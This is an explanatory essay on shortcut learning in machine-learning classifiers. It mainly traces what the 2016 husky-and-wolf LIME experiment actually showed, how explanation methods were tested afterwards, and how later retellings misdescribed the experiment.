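# Husky, asthma, ruler and COVID X-ray: what four well-known examples of shortcut learning actually showed

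## What a shortcut is, and what it takes to show that a model uses one

Shortcut learning is a failure in machine learning in which a program gets the right answers by relying on an incidental feature of its examples, such as the background of a photograph, and goes wrong once that feature changes. Teachers, journalists and researchers often explain it with one of four stories. A neural network learned to tell huskies from wolves, but its makers discovered that it only detected snow. A hospital's neural network learned that asthma protects people against pneumonia. A skin cancer classifier turned out to detect the rulers that dermatologists lay beside suspicious moles. Programs that seemed to find COVID-19 in chest X-rays were picking up lettering and other marks on the images.

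Each story has a factual basis but differs from its source in an important way. Researchers deliberately built the wolf classifier to rely on snow so they could test a method of explaining models. They saw the asthma pattern directly in one model and inferred it in another. The ruler story began as a remark, and experiments followed later. The problem in the COVID work came from the datasets, in which an image's source revealed its label.

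The short versions also appear in research papers. Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026), in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, state the ruler story in one sentence, as an established fact about image-recognition networks. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* names hospital fonts, chest drains and the patient's position as the shortcuts in the COVID story.

### Classifiers and what they learn from

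A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of labels, such as wolf or dog for a photograph, or high risk or low risk for a patient's record. Developers collect correctly labeled examples, called training data, and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. Because the procedure adjusts the numbers only to improve that match, the program can end up relying on snow in the background if snow predicts the labels well.

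Logistic regression is one of the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results into a score *s*, and converts the score into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a large positive score gives one near 100%. A neural network stacks many layers of these weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step between them, and may contain millions of weights. The layers let it work directly from pixels, but nobody can tell what the weights do together just by reading them.

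An interpretable model is one whose learned rules or terms a person can read directly. It might be a list of if-then rules, or an additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature. Logistic regression often qualifies, but *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the source of the husky story, points out that no user can follow a linear model in which hundreds or thousands of features play a significant part. The distinction matters most for the asthma story, because a rule that lowers the risk score of asthma patients is visible in an interpretable model, whereas in a neural network somebody has to infer it.

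### The word "shortcut"

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the available data, is not what the developers meant the model to use, and fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the term its current use. It brought together failures that researchers had been discussing under older names, such as "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect", named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's involuntary cues.

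"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example in which a small neural network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures laid out the same way, but no better than random guessing when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned to use location. It could also have solved the problem by using shape or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. As long as the test pictures follow the training layout, a test score cannot show which of these three rules the network uses.

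Researchers have not settled on a term or definition since. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, survey much the same subject under the name "spurious correlations", links between the label and non-essential features such as background or texture, which tend to change when real-world data shift. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 papers to see why researchers object to such correlations, and a paper could give more than one reason. In 44% of the papers the objection was that the correlation does not carry over to new data, in 36% that it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it is harmful, and in 18% that a human would not use it. Only 4% used the statistician's definition, a correlation that is not causal. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) still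 finds no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature.

Authors also disagree on whether "shortcut" refers to the cue or to the model's use of it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that tries to make the vocabulary consistent, applies the term only once a model bases its decisions on the cue. One practical advantage of using the word for the cue is that it leaves open whether any particular model uses it.

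### The snow rule in numbers

In an invented collection of 100 wolf photographs and 100 dog photographs, 95 of the wolves and 5 of the dogs stand on snow. A rule that labels every photograph with snow "wolf" and every other photograph "dog" gets 95 wolves and 95 dogs right, which is 190 out of 200, or 95%.

Developers normally check a classifier with a held-out test, in which they set aside part of the collection before training and measure accuracy on it afterwards. The set-aside photographs have the same pattern of snow, so the snow rule scores about 95% there as well. An external test uses data from a different source, such as another photographer or another hospital. Suppose the new photographs show 100 wolves and 100 dogs, and half of each stand on snow. The rule gets 50 wolves and 50 dogs right, which is 50%, the same as random guessing. With equal numbers of each animal, the rule scores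 50% whenever snow is equally common behind both. If a share *p* of each stand on snow, the rule is right about *p* of the wolves and 1 − *p* of the dogs, which averages to one half.

Now imagine a second classifier that goes by the animal and gets 80% right everywhere. The held-out test ranks it below the snow rule.

Ribeiro and colleagues reported a real case of this in the same paper as the husky experiment. They trained a classifier to sort posts from online discussion groups into Christianity and atheism. The word "Posting", unrelated to either subject, appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier scored 94.0% on held-out posts but 57.3% on web pages about the two subjects, 819 for each. A second version, trained after people had removed many of the features that would not generalise, scored lower on held-out posts (88.6%) and higher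 on the web pages (69.0%). Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages. The removed features don't explain the whole fall from 94.0% to 57.3%, because the cleaned version also lost almost 20 points. Either web pages differ from posts in other ways or the cleaning missed something. The gap of 11.7 points between the two versions on the web pages is a fairer estimate of how much the removed features reduced accuracy.

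"Posting" is a found shortcut, meaning it was already in the data without anyone putting it there. The snow behind the wolves in the husky demonstration is a planted shortcut, which researchers deliberately put in the training data to test a method or a person. Planted shortcuts are useful because the researchers know the right answer in advance. They can't show how often such cues occur in ordinary data, because the researchers chose how often they would appear.

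The shortcuts that researchers find often come from a confounder, a factor that is tied to both the input and the label and creates a misleading association between them. Suppose one hospital treats most of the severe cases and also prints its name in the corner of every X-ray. The hospital is the confounder, and the printed name is the shortcut. Much of the machine-learning literature also calls the printed name a confounder, which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* advises against.

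### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says that a classifier "was really just detecting snow" may be making any of four claims:

1. Snow correlates with the label in the data.
2. The model relies on snow.
3. That reliance lowers the model's accuracy elsewhere.
4. The errors harmed somebody.

None of these implies the next one down.

Checking whether snow correlates with a label only requires noting which photographs contain snow and comparing those notes with the labels. This involves no model, so it cannot show what any model does. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) built sound datasets with five different planted correlations and trained classifiers on them. It found shortcut learning in four of the cases. In the fifth, the cue was also present in the data, but the paper found no sign that the classifier used it.

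A model relies on a cue if changing the cue, with all else kept the same, changes the model's output. To test whether a classifier relies on snow, one can take a photograph of a dog on grass, replace the grass with snow without altering the dog, and run the classifier again. If the answer changes from "dog" to "wolf", the classifier relies on snow. If the probability of "wolf" only rises from 10% to 35%, the label stays the same, but the classifier still relies on snow to a lesser degree.

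It is hard to make an edit that changes only the suspected shortcut. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), which deals with systems for detecting faked speech, describes the same ideal test but notes that some edits to a recording can also mask the legitimate evidence. If performance drops after such an edit, the model could have been relying on the shortcut or on the masked evidence. Pasting snow over the dog's legs would create the same ambiguity.

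Researchers therefore often offer weaker evidence. A common kind comes from explanation methods, which estimate what parts of an input led a model to its output, usually as a coloured map laid over the image. Such a map can suggest what to test. But *Mask of Truth*, a study that covered up different parts of medical images, found that, in photographs of the eye, a model could focus on the correct region without using the correct feature inside it. Researchers also show that a cue can be decoded from a network's internal layers. This evidence is weaker still, because information can be easy to decode from a late layer and play no part in the output, as *Inference Dynamics* (2026) notes.

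An external test is needed to show whether relying on a cue lowers accuracy elsewhere, and researchers need to specify which new conditions the model should handle. Bell and Wang complain that they rarely do. The snow rule would keep its 95% accuracy in any country where snow distinguishes wolves from dogs as well as it did in the training photographs. A poor external result does not identify the cue responsible, because a new hospital has different machines, patients and diagnostic habits all at once. Even a plausible cue may not be the cause. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) devised a direct test for shortcut learning in radiology and dermatology models. Among the models that performed unequally across patient groups, they found instances in which shortcuts were not responsible. The third claim therefore requires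 both an external test that shows the loss of accuracy and a controlled change that ties the loss to the cue.

Showing that a shortcut harmed patients requires records of whether a hospital ran the model, which decisions it changed, and what then happened to the patients. Writers on the subject easily skip this step. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) goes from reliance on spurious correlations to harm to patients in one sentence. That sentence fairly describes what can happen, but readers may well remember it as something that did happen. For the COVID models, there is some evidence against such harm. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a systematic review, carried out a year into the pandemic, that found a lack of clinically viable imaging models, and it names shortcut learning as a major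 reason. A model that never reached a clinic cannot have misdiagnosed anyone there, but a review of research doesn't record which models hospitals actually ran.

### What to ask of each case

Four questions sort most of this out.

**Which model was it?** Retellings tend to say "neural network" regardless of the source, but the kind of model affects what it can learn and what a person can find out by inspecting it. For example, Geirhos and colleagues write that a convolutional network, the type most common in image recognition, could not have used the location shortcut in their star-and-moon problem because of its design.

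The cue may be in the data because someone planted it, because the collection process introduced it, or because it reflects a real regularity in the world.

**Who noticed it, and how?** People can notice a shortcut in very different ways: by reading a rule in an interpretable model, inspecting a coloured map or guessing from experience.

**What did anyone measure?** The answer may be a count, a controlled change to the cue, accuracy on outside data, or nothing.

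Nobody can answer these questions about an older story. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, but the network only learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that traces the story back through decades of retellings, found no original source. The versions disagree about the decade, the country, the number of photographs, the cue, and whether the program was a neural network. The essay's best candidate for the origin is a talk in the early 1960s, at which the computer scientist Edward Fredkin stood up and suggested that a network trained on tank pictures was only separating bright pictures from dim ones. The essay found no evidence that anybody confirmed his suggestion.

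## The husky and wolf classifier: a shortcut planted to test an explanation method

Unlike the tank story, the husky story was documented by the people who ran the experiment. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin had invented LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method that explains one prediction at a time. In section 6.4 of *Why Should I Trust You?* they tested whether people who looked at LIME's explanations would notice that a classifier had learned the wrong thing. They deliberately trained a flawed classifier for the test so that they could be certain it had.

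### Building the bad classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues chose 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They fed the photographs into Inception, an image-recognition network that Google had already trained, and took the output of its first max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value from each small neighbourhood. They then trained a logistic regression on those values to classify each photograph as a wolf or a husky.

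They then ran the classifier on 60 more photographs. It predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. They wrote that they had "trained this bad classifier intentionally".

The remark about a light background matters because nothing in the training separated snow from other pale ground. The classifier may have responded to brightness in the lower part of the picture, so calling it a "snow detector" is slightly too specific.

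The paper describes the rule but doesn't report how many of the 60 photographs followed it. It also reports no controlled test, such as swapping the background behind a husky, to check that the classifier relied on this cue. It would still be surprising if the classifier had relied on anything else, because the cue separated the two classes perfectly in the training photographs, and the early layers of an image network mostly register simple things like edges and patches of colour.

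The husky and wolf classifier was a logistic regression on features from Google's neural network. The network turned each photograph into numbers, and only the regression learned from the wolf and husky photographs. Ribeiro and colleagues don't always make this distinction clear. In their results they write that the subjects speculated about what "the neural network" was picking up on, and the list of contributions at the front of their paper mentions the predictions of a neural network on images, apparently referring to this experiment. The distinction matters because a simple model fitted to 20 hand-picked photographs is weak evidence about what a full network would learn from thousands of ordinary ones.

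### How LIME explains a prediction

LIME works by running a classifier many times on altered copies of one input, so it needs no access to the classifier's internals. *LIME*, an April 2016 blog post introducing the method, illustrates this with the sentence "I hate this movie". The software deletes words at random to get fragments such as "I hate movie" and "I this movie", and the classifier's predictions for these fragments show that "hate" is the word that matters.

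For a photograph, LIME first divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It makes many copies of the photograph with random patches greyed out, runs the classifier on each copy, and records the probability of "wolf". For each copy, LIME codes a patch as 1 if it is unchanged and 0 if it is greyed out. It then fits a small linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from these 1s and 0s, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. It shows the user the patches with the largest positive coefficients as the explanation, with the rest of the picture greyed out.

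In the notation of the paper, the explanation of a photograph *x* is

ξ(*x*) = the *g* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, Π) + Ω(*g*)

where *f* is the classifier and *g* is a candidate linear model. Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. For images it is infinite if *g* uses more than *K* patches and zero otherwise, which amounts to a cap on the length of the explanation. *L* measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near the photograph:

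*L*(*f*, *g*, Π) = Σ Π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

Here *z* is an altered copy and *z*′ is its list of ones and zeros. The closeness weight is Π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as *D* grows. Finding the exact best *g* under the cap is too slow, so LIME first selects *K* patches with the standard Lasso technique and then fits their coefficients by least squares. Explaining one prediction of the full Inception network took Ribeiro and colleagues around ten minutes, nearly all of it spent running the network.

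A toy photograph with three patches makes this concrete. Suppose the patches are snow, a husky's face and some trees, and suppose the classifier gives a 0.9 probability of "wolf" whenever it gets the snow and 0.1 whenever it doesn't. For simplicity, let *D*² be the number of missing patches and σ² be 2. There are eight possible copies:

| Snow | Face | Trees | Probability of "wolf" | Closeness weight |
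|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.22 |

The linear model 0.1 + 0.8 × snow + 0 × face + 0 × trees matches all eight rows exactly, so no other model can have a lower error. Because only snow has a nonzero coefficient, a user would see a patch of snow on a grey background, and would have good reason to worry about a classifier that predicts "wolf" from that patch.

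The toy example works neatly because the classifier's output is a sum of separate contributions. Suppose the trees are covered in snow too, and the classifier gives 0.9 if the snow, the trees or both are visible, and 0.1 otherwise. If all eight copies count equally, the best linear model is 0.3 + 0.4 × snow + 0.4 × trees. It predicts an impossible probability of 1.1 for the original photograph. It also implies that greying out the snow would lower the probability by 0.4, but the probability would not change as long as the trees stayed visible.

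### What the 27 students answered

The subjects were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Ribeiro and colleagues first showed them ten photographs, half of wolves and half of huskies, with the classifier's answers but no explanations. The classifier got eight right, but it called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students were asked whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again. Three independent evaluators read the answers to judge which students had understood the role of snow.

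| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations revealed less than the story suggests, because almost half the students had named snow before seeing them. The students had been trained to think about this kind of failure, and both errors they were shown pointed to the background. A developer whose photographs all followed the snow pattern would not have seen such errors.

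Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small, but chance is not the main worry with the snow result. The paper gives only totals, so nobody can tell how many students changed their answers in each direction. Still, only two failed to name snow at the end, so at most two can have dropped it, and between 13 and 15 must have started naming it. If students had switched at random, a split as lopsided as 15 to 2 would come up about once in 400 times. The evidence for the fall in trust is weaker. Depending on how many students switched each way, chance would produce a split that lopsided between once in 64 times and once in 11.

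The bigger problem is that no control group saw the photographs twice without explanations, so we don't know how many students would have thought of snow just by looking again, or by wondering why they were asked the same question twice. This could account for some of the jump from 12 to 25, though I think few readers would attribute all of it to that.

The experiment also had no good classifier for comparison. Every student saw explanations of a bad one, so trust may have fallen because the explanations revealed this classifier's flaw, or because grey pictures with a few visible patches make any classifier look untrustworthy.

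### Running the husky test again with control groups

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) made some of the missing comparisons in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They used a similar set of husky and wolf photographs, recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and assigned about 30 different people to each condition. They also dropped the question about trust. Participants studied some photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers to new photographs without seeing any explanations. Participants should do well at this if they have worked out the snow rule, but not if they merely like the explanations.

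By the third round, people who had never seen an explanation predicted the classifier's output correctly 62.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A control group, which saw maps that looked like explanations but carried no information about the classifier, scored 61.4%. Groups with real explanations scored between 67.9% and 84.1%, depending on the method. The study didn't include LIME. The most similar method tested was probably occlusion, which also involves covering parts of the picture and measuring how the output changes, and that group scored 78.1%.

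So explanations can help people find a planted background, and they help more than repeated looking does. This supports the general idea better than the 2016 experiment does. But when the study asked people to understand why a classifier made mistakes on ordinary photographs from the ImageNet collection, none of the same methods worked better than having no explanation. The husky task seems about as favourable to explanations as a task can be, because the cue is large, visible and easy to name.

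Even on the husky task, the benefit of explanations depends on the method. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used the task as one of three in a study with 465 participants. The group without explanations went from 65.7% in the first round to 70.3% in the third. A group using ACE, an established method that groups recurring pieces of images into "concepts", went from 60.4% to 74.6%. On the study's overall score, ACE was 1% better than no explanations, and the researchers' own method did significantly better than ACE. *CRAFT* (2022) also reused the 2016 husky scenario, which has become a sort of standard exercise, and again tested each person under a single condition.

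### The Utrecht reproduction

These studies deal with the human half of the experiment. A student at Utrecht University repeated the other half, the classifier and LIME's explanations of it. In *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*, van Busschbach (2023) wrote a new implementation of LIME and trained a new husky and wolf classifier with the same planted snow. This short bachelor's thesis had no human subjects. It is best read as a careful student project, and it is useful partly for what went wrong.

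The original photographs were not available, so van Busschbach collected new ones from Google Images and shrank them to 128 by 128 pixels. The training set had ten photographs of each animal, and the test set had five of each. The logistic regression used the raw red, green and blue values of the pixels, without a neural network. It classified 7 of the 10 test photographs correctly, mislabeling two huskies as wolves and one wolf as a husky.

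The 70% score is modest, since tossing a coin would get 7 or more out of 10 right about 17% of the time. The test photographs had the same planted snow, so a perfect snow rule would have scored 10 out of 10. This classifier had picked up something connected with pale areas, but it didn't detect snow reliably.

Van Busschbach used LIME to generate explanations for three photographs. For a wolf on snow, LIME marked snowy patches in the lower half and the wolf's brown leg. Van Busschbach then checked the training photographs and found that all the wolves were brown and that most of the photographs showed part of the wolf where the leg was. Someone who selects photographs for one cue can introduce another by accident, and this would be hard to avoid with ten photographs per class. The 2016 classifier was trained on the same total number of photographs, so the same may have happened there.

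When the classifier mislabeled a husky on snow as a wolf, LIME again highlighted mostly snow. This example is the closest match to the famous picture, and van Busschbach reasonably counts it as a success.

For a photograph of an ordinary husky, LIME marked nothing, because every patch got a weight of zero. The classifier had called the photograph a husky because it lacked white at the bottom. Greying out patches can remove white but can't add any, so the classifier still classified every altered copy as a husky, and the linear model had no differences to learn from. Recording probabilities, as in the toy case, might have left some faint differences. LIME has this limitation when a classifier relies on the absence of something, because there is no patch to switch off.

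The thesis also found that the marked patches changed somewhat with the number of altered copies and with the random seed, the number that determines which patches the software switches off. Changing the replacement colour from grey to black also changed which patches scored highest. Snow was still recognisable as the theme, but van Busschbach concluded that LIME was too inconsistent for uses with serious consequences.

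The thesis may have applied LIME incorrectly, which weakens that conclusion. It describes a linear model that gave altered copies more weight the more they differed from the original photograph, whereas LIME gives more weight to closer copies. If the code did this too, it may have caused some of the instability.

### How reliable LIME is

The thesis was probably right about these weaknesses, since better-equipped studies have found them too. *SAM* (2020), a study of how explanation methods react to their settings, found that LIME's maps often change with the random seed and the number of altered copies. Using more copies reduces the randomness but requires running the classifier more times.

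The replacement colour causes a problem that more computing does not fix. Ribeiro and colleagues describe greying patches out, but LIME's standard software fills each patch with the patch's own average colour. For snow, that colour is off-white, so in the toy case a patch with the snow "switched off" would still look like snow to the classifier. The classifier would output 0.9 for all eight copies, every coefficient would be zero, and LIME would fail to identify the snow as the one thing the classifier relies on.

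Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, noticed this and used it to cast doubt on the husky result. They gave the husky picture from the 2016 paper to a different model, the complete Inception v3 network, which identified it as an Eskimo dog with 83% probability. When they covered everything except one patch with average colours, Eskimo dog was still the top answer, at 77%. When they used black instead, the top answer changed to Siberian husky, at 59%, and Eskimo dog got only 9%. They also ran into the problem with sums. The two top patches had coefficients of 0.4 and 0.3, yet uncovering the second one as well raised the probability only from 77% to 81%.

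This argument about LIME is good, but it is weak when applied to the husky experiment, because Sokol and Flach examined a different model that nobody had trained to rely on snow. If a cover that looks like snow introduces an error, the error should make snow seem less important than it is. An explanation that picks out snow anyway is, if anything, more believable. The 60 further photographs also suggested, without LIME, that the husky classifier relied on snow or pale ground.

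Researchers were still studying the colour problem in 2026. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared ways of covering patches and concluded that average colours should be avoided. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight simple replacement colours on a photograph of a sticking plaster, and LIME did not rank the plaster as the most important patch with any of them. They propose having a second AI model paint a plausible background over each missing patch. With this method, LIME ranked the plaster first in the same photograph.

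LIME's results also depend on how the software divides the picture into patches. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) examined a network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and forms. Many of the documents carry printed identification codes that reveal their type, and earlier research had shown that classifiers rely on these codes. The team ran LIME once with ordinary superpixels and once with patches that followed the blocks of text. In 15 of 60 documents, the text-block version ranked the code as the most important patch. The ordinary version put the code in its top five for only 5 of those 15, and in the other 10 the code's average rank was about 39th. This comparison favours the text-block version because it includes only documents where that version ranked the code first. Even so, someone looking at the ordinary version's top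 five patches would have missed a well-documented shortcut in most of these documents.

Some evidence also supports LIME. In the 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple text classifiers that used at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proved that LIME's image explanations make sense for linear models and for simple shape detectors. The husky classifier, a logistic regression on early image features, is probably close to that kind of model. A large snowy patch in a photograph is also much easier to isolate than a tiny code on a page. LIME's success with the huskies is therefore believable, but it is weak evidence that LIME would work in harder cases.

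### When people don't know what to look for

Almost half of the students in 2016 had already thought of the cue. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) similarly planted a different background for each dog breed (snow for Great Pyrenees), and the researchers again knew the cue in advance. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) set out to test the harder case, in which the person inspecting the model doesn't know what might be wrong with it.

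The researchers planted three cues: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They also measured whether the models relied on these cues, which the husky paper didn't do. A model counted as relying on a cue if adding it to other images changed the model's answer to the matching class for more than 85% of them. In the normal models kept for comparison, the figure was below 10%.

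The coloured maps tended to highlight the tag when the researchers knew about it and looked at images that contained it, but gave little sign of a problem when the researchers looked only at images without it. The blur was hard to detect either way. The maps also often highlighted the tag for normal models, which didn't use it, so a person who trusted the maps would have wrongly concluded that these models relied on the tag.

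In a later study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who had heard nothing about planted cues gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 with no explanation and 3 with each of three explanation methods. The explanations made people a little more cautious, but none of these groups clearly rejected the model. Among participants who knew there might be such cues, only one method brought the median down to 2, and that method requires the user to name the suspected cue and test for it.

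Adebayo and colleagues didn't test LIME, so none of this counts directly against it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also argues in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective for unknown cues. But the result from Adebayo and colleagues suggests that the explanations in the 2016 study may mainly have helped students confirm a suspicion that the photographs had already raised.

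### What planting a shortcut is good for

When 25 students named snow, Ribeiro and colleagues could mark them correct, because they had put it there.

Planting a shortcut also lets researchers repeat a test many times. In the same paper, the team added ten meaningless features to collections of book and DVD reviews. In training, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other, and in the final test it was equally common in both. They then made pairs of classifiers that looked equally good on validation data but differed by at least five points in the final test. A simulated user was programmed to distrust the meaningless features whenever they appeared in an explanation. Over 800 runs, it picked the better classifier more often with LIME than with a simpler explanation method.

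How far to trust an explanation method in practice also depends on how common shortcuts are, which planted cases can't show. For example, a method might flag 90% of models that rely on a shortcut and 30% of models that don't. Experiments with planted shortcuts and normal models can measure both rates. But if 10 out of 100 models in ordinary practice rely on shortcuts, the method correctly flags 9 and wrongly flags 27, so a flag is right a quarter of the time. If 50 of the 100 do, it correctly flags 45 and wrongly flags 15, so a flag is right three quarters of the time.

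The husky experiment shows that LIME's explanations can help people notice a planted flaw, subject to the reservations about control groups. It gives no reason to expect snow behind every wolf in an ordinary collection of wolf and husky photographs.

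## How the husky demonstration came to be told as a discovery

The 2016 paper describes a classifier that the researchers made bad on purpose, to see who would notice. People usually tell the story as an honest attempt that went wrong, in which researchers wanted a program that could tell wolves from huskies, built one that did well, and then found that it was relying on the snow. This version was in circulation by June 2017, ten months after the paper was published, and the researchers' own talks may have helped spread it.

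### The researchers' own talks

Ribeiro did mention the planting in public, in a 2016 episode of the Data Skeptic podcast, *Trusting Machine Learning Models with LIME*. He told the story of the army's tank detector, which he said might not be true, and said his team had tried to replicate it with dogs and wolves. He said people attributed the classifier's answers to features such as the husky's nose or the wolf's eyes, although the team had trained "the neural-network to detect snow".

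The husky experiment therefore deliberately re-created the tank story, which nobody has been able to confirm. Unlike the tank story, it had a published source with photographs. Like many retellings, Ribeiro's account mistakenly says that the neural network, rather than the logistic regression, learned about the snow.

Singh presents the same material as a surprise in the slides for *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions*. Singh first asks the audience whether they would adopt a dog based on a classifier's answer, then shows a slide of predictions captioned "Only 1 mistake!" After some questions about whether anyone can trust a black box, Singh shows the slide again with an added line, "We've built a snow detector…". The line appears later as "a great snow detector", under the heading "Neural Network Explanations".

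The text on the slides doesn't include the fact that the researchers picked the photographs to get this result. Singh may well have said so aloud. A later slide, "Did they notice it?", gives the results for the 27 students. An attentive listener could also have worked it out from that slide, because the researchers had to know about the flaw before they could test whether students noticed it. But "We've built a snow detector" is easy to hear as a rueful admission. The slide also shows only one mistake, which makes the flaw harder to guess than it was for the students, who saw two.

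In slides from November 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues also called the students experts, putting their results under the question "Did ML experts notice it?"

*Husky or wolf?* (UCI Applied Innovation, 2017), a news report on a talk that Singh gave on 12 July 2017, does not mention that the snow bias was planted. The report, published that August by the University of California, Irvine, says that one of Singh's students made the classifier in a few hours and that it "seemed to work—at first". In this account, Singh then showed that the classifier was only recognising snow.

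A speaker has a good reason to delay saying that the flaw was planted. The experiment only worked because the students didn't know, and an audience taken through the same steps can make the same mistake, which they will remember better than a description of it. But listeners also remember the order in which they learned things. Because they believed the classifier worked before they heard about the snow, they may easily assume the same was true of the researchers.

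### Second-hand versions

It isn't clear whether later writers took the story from a talk, from the paper or from each other. The version that presents the shortcut as accidental appears in an article by Evgeniy Nikolaychuk dated 9 June 2017, a month before Singh's talk at Irvine. In the passage quoted in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, a neural network learns that wolves stand on snow and dogs on grass. The grass seems to be Nikolaychuk's addition, since the 2016 paper says only that the huskies had no snow behind them.

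Gwern Branwen included this passage in the essay on the tank legend because of its "family resemblance" to the tank story, and joked that in another 25 years students might hear about ecologists who once trained a network to count wolves. Ribeiro said in an interview that his team had the tank story in mind when they designed the experiment, which explains the resemblance. Branwen also checked the passage against the 2016 paper, found the sentence about intentionally training the classifier, and concluded that Nikolaychuk had apparently misremembered.

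Branwen quoted the paper to correct someone else's account of it, but made a small error by calling the model a "snow-detector NN", meaning a neural network. The error is partly due to the paper's loose wording.

By October 2018, one retelling had linked snow to dogs instead of wolves. In *Is this a wolf?*, a blog post for the US research organisation MITRE, Boozarjomehri imagines an algorithm that calls a corgi a dog because of the snow and the lack of trees behind it. The 2016 classifier would presumably have called a corgi on snow a wolf. The corgi is hypothetical, but Boozarjomehri credits the LIME research with this example of a classifier "focusing on unintended features of images", even though the LIME researchers intended their classifier to use snow.

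An unsigned summary of the paper on a site of reading notes, also titled *LIME* and last modified in July 2019, correctly places the snow behind the wolves but adds a result that the paper doesn't report. Its writer claims that the classifier performed well on the validation dataset because all the wolves in training had snow behind them. The 2016 paper gives no validation accuracy for the huskies. It describes how the classifier behaved on 60 further photographs without counting the right answers, and the figure of eight out of ten comes from a set that the researchers put together for the students. The writer may have been thinking of another experiment in the same paper, on posts about atheism and Christianity, in which held-out accuracy was misleadingly high. Or the writer may have assumed a good result, since people expect test scores to have looked fine if a flaw went unnoticed.

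A draft lesson on AI in biomedical research, The Carpentries Incubator's *Problems with AI*, tells the story under the heading "When the Machine Learns Something Unexpected". It describes the model as a neural network whose layers are hard to inspect, so students learn that they need a method for highlighting the important pixels. The lesson correctly reports eight right answers out of ten, but it credits the pictures to a second-hand source, a 2018 paper on the ethics of everyday AI by Philippe Besse and colleagues.

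*Chihuahua or Muffin?*, an undated blog post by the AI company Aveni, changes several details. It dates the paper to 2017 and describes a model that starts out with high accuracy. Most of the huskies have snow behind them and the wolves don't, so the model labels a wolf on snow as a husky. The researchers discover this when they look more closely with interpretability tools. These details fit together so well that a reader would have no reason to suspect that the animals had been swapped.

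A post by the consultancy Capgemini may be a looser retelling of the 2016 husky experiment, or it may describe a separate incident. It involves no wolves. A model for recognising dog breeds keeps identifying poodles, dalmatians and bulldogs as huskies, and the frustrated data scientists find, to their "collective surprise", that it is using the snow and trees in the background. If the post does derive from the 2016 experiment, the researchers who planned the flaw have been replaced by data scientists who were surprised by it.

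### Textbooks, teaching material and guidance

More careful writers also omit the fact that the researchers planted the snow cue. The *Introduction* to Christoph Molnar's online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites the 2016 paper and correctly describes a wolf and dog classifier that relied on snow. Molnar lists it with two other "Clever Hans" predictors, a whale detector that used artifacts in audio files and an image classifier that used text on the images. He says none of the three flaws lowered performance on the test set, but the 2016 paper reports no test-set performance for the husky classifier. The only published results are for ten photographs that the researchers chose, which aren't a proper test set, and the snow rule caused both errors in those ten.

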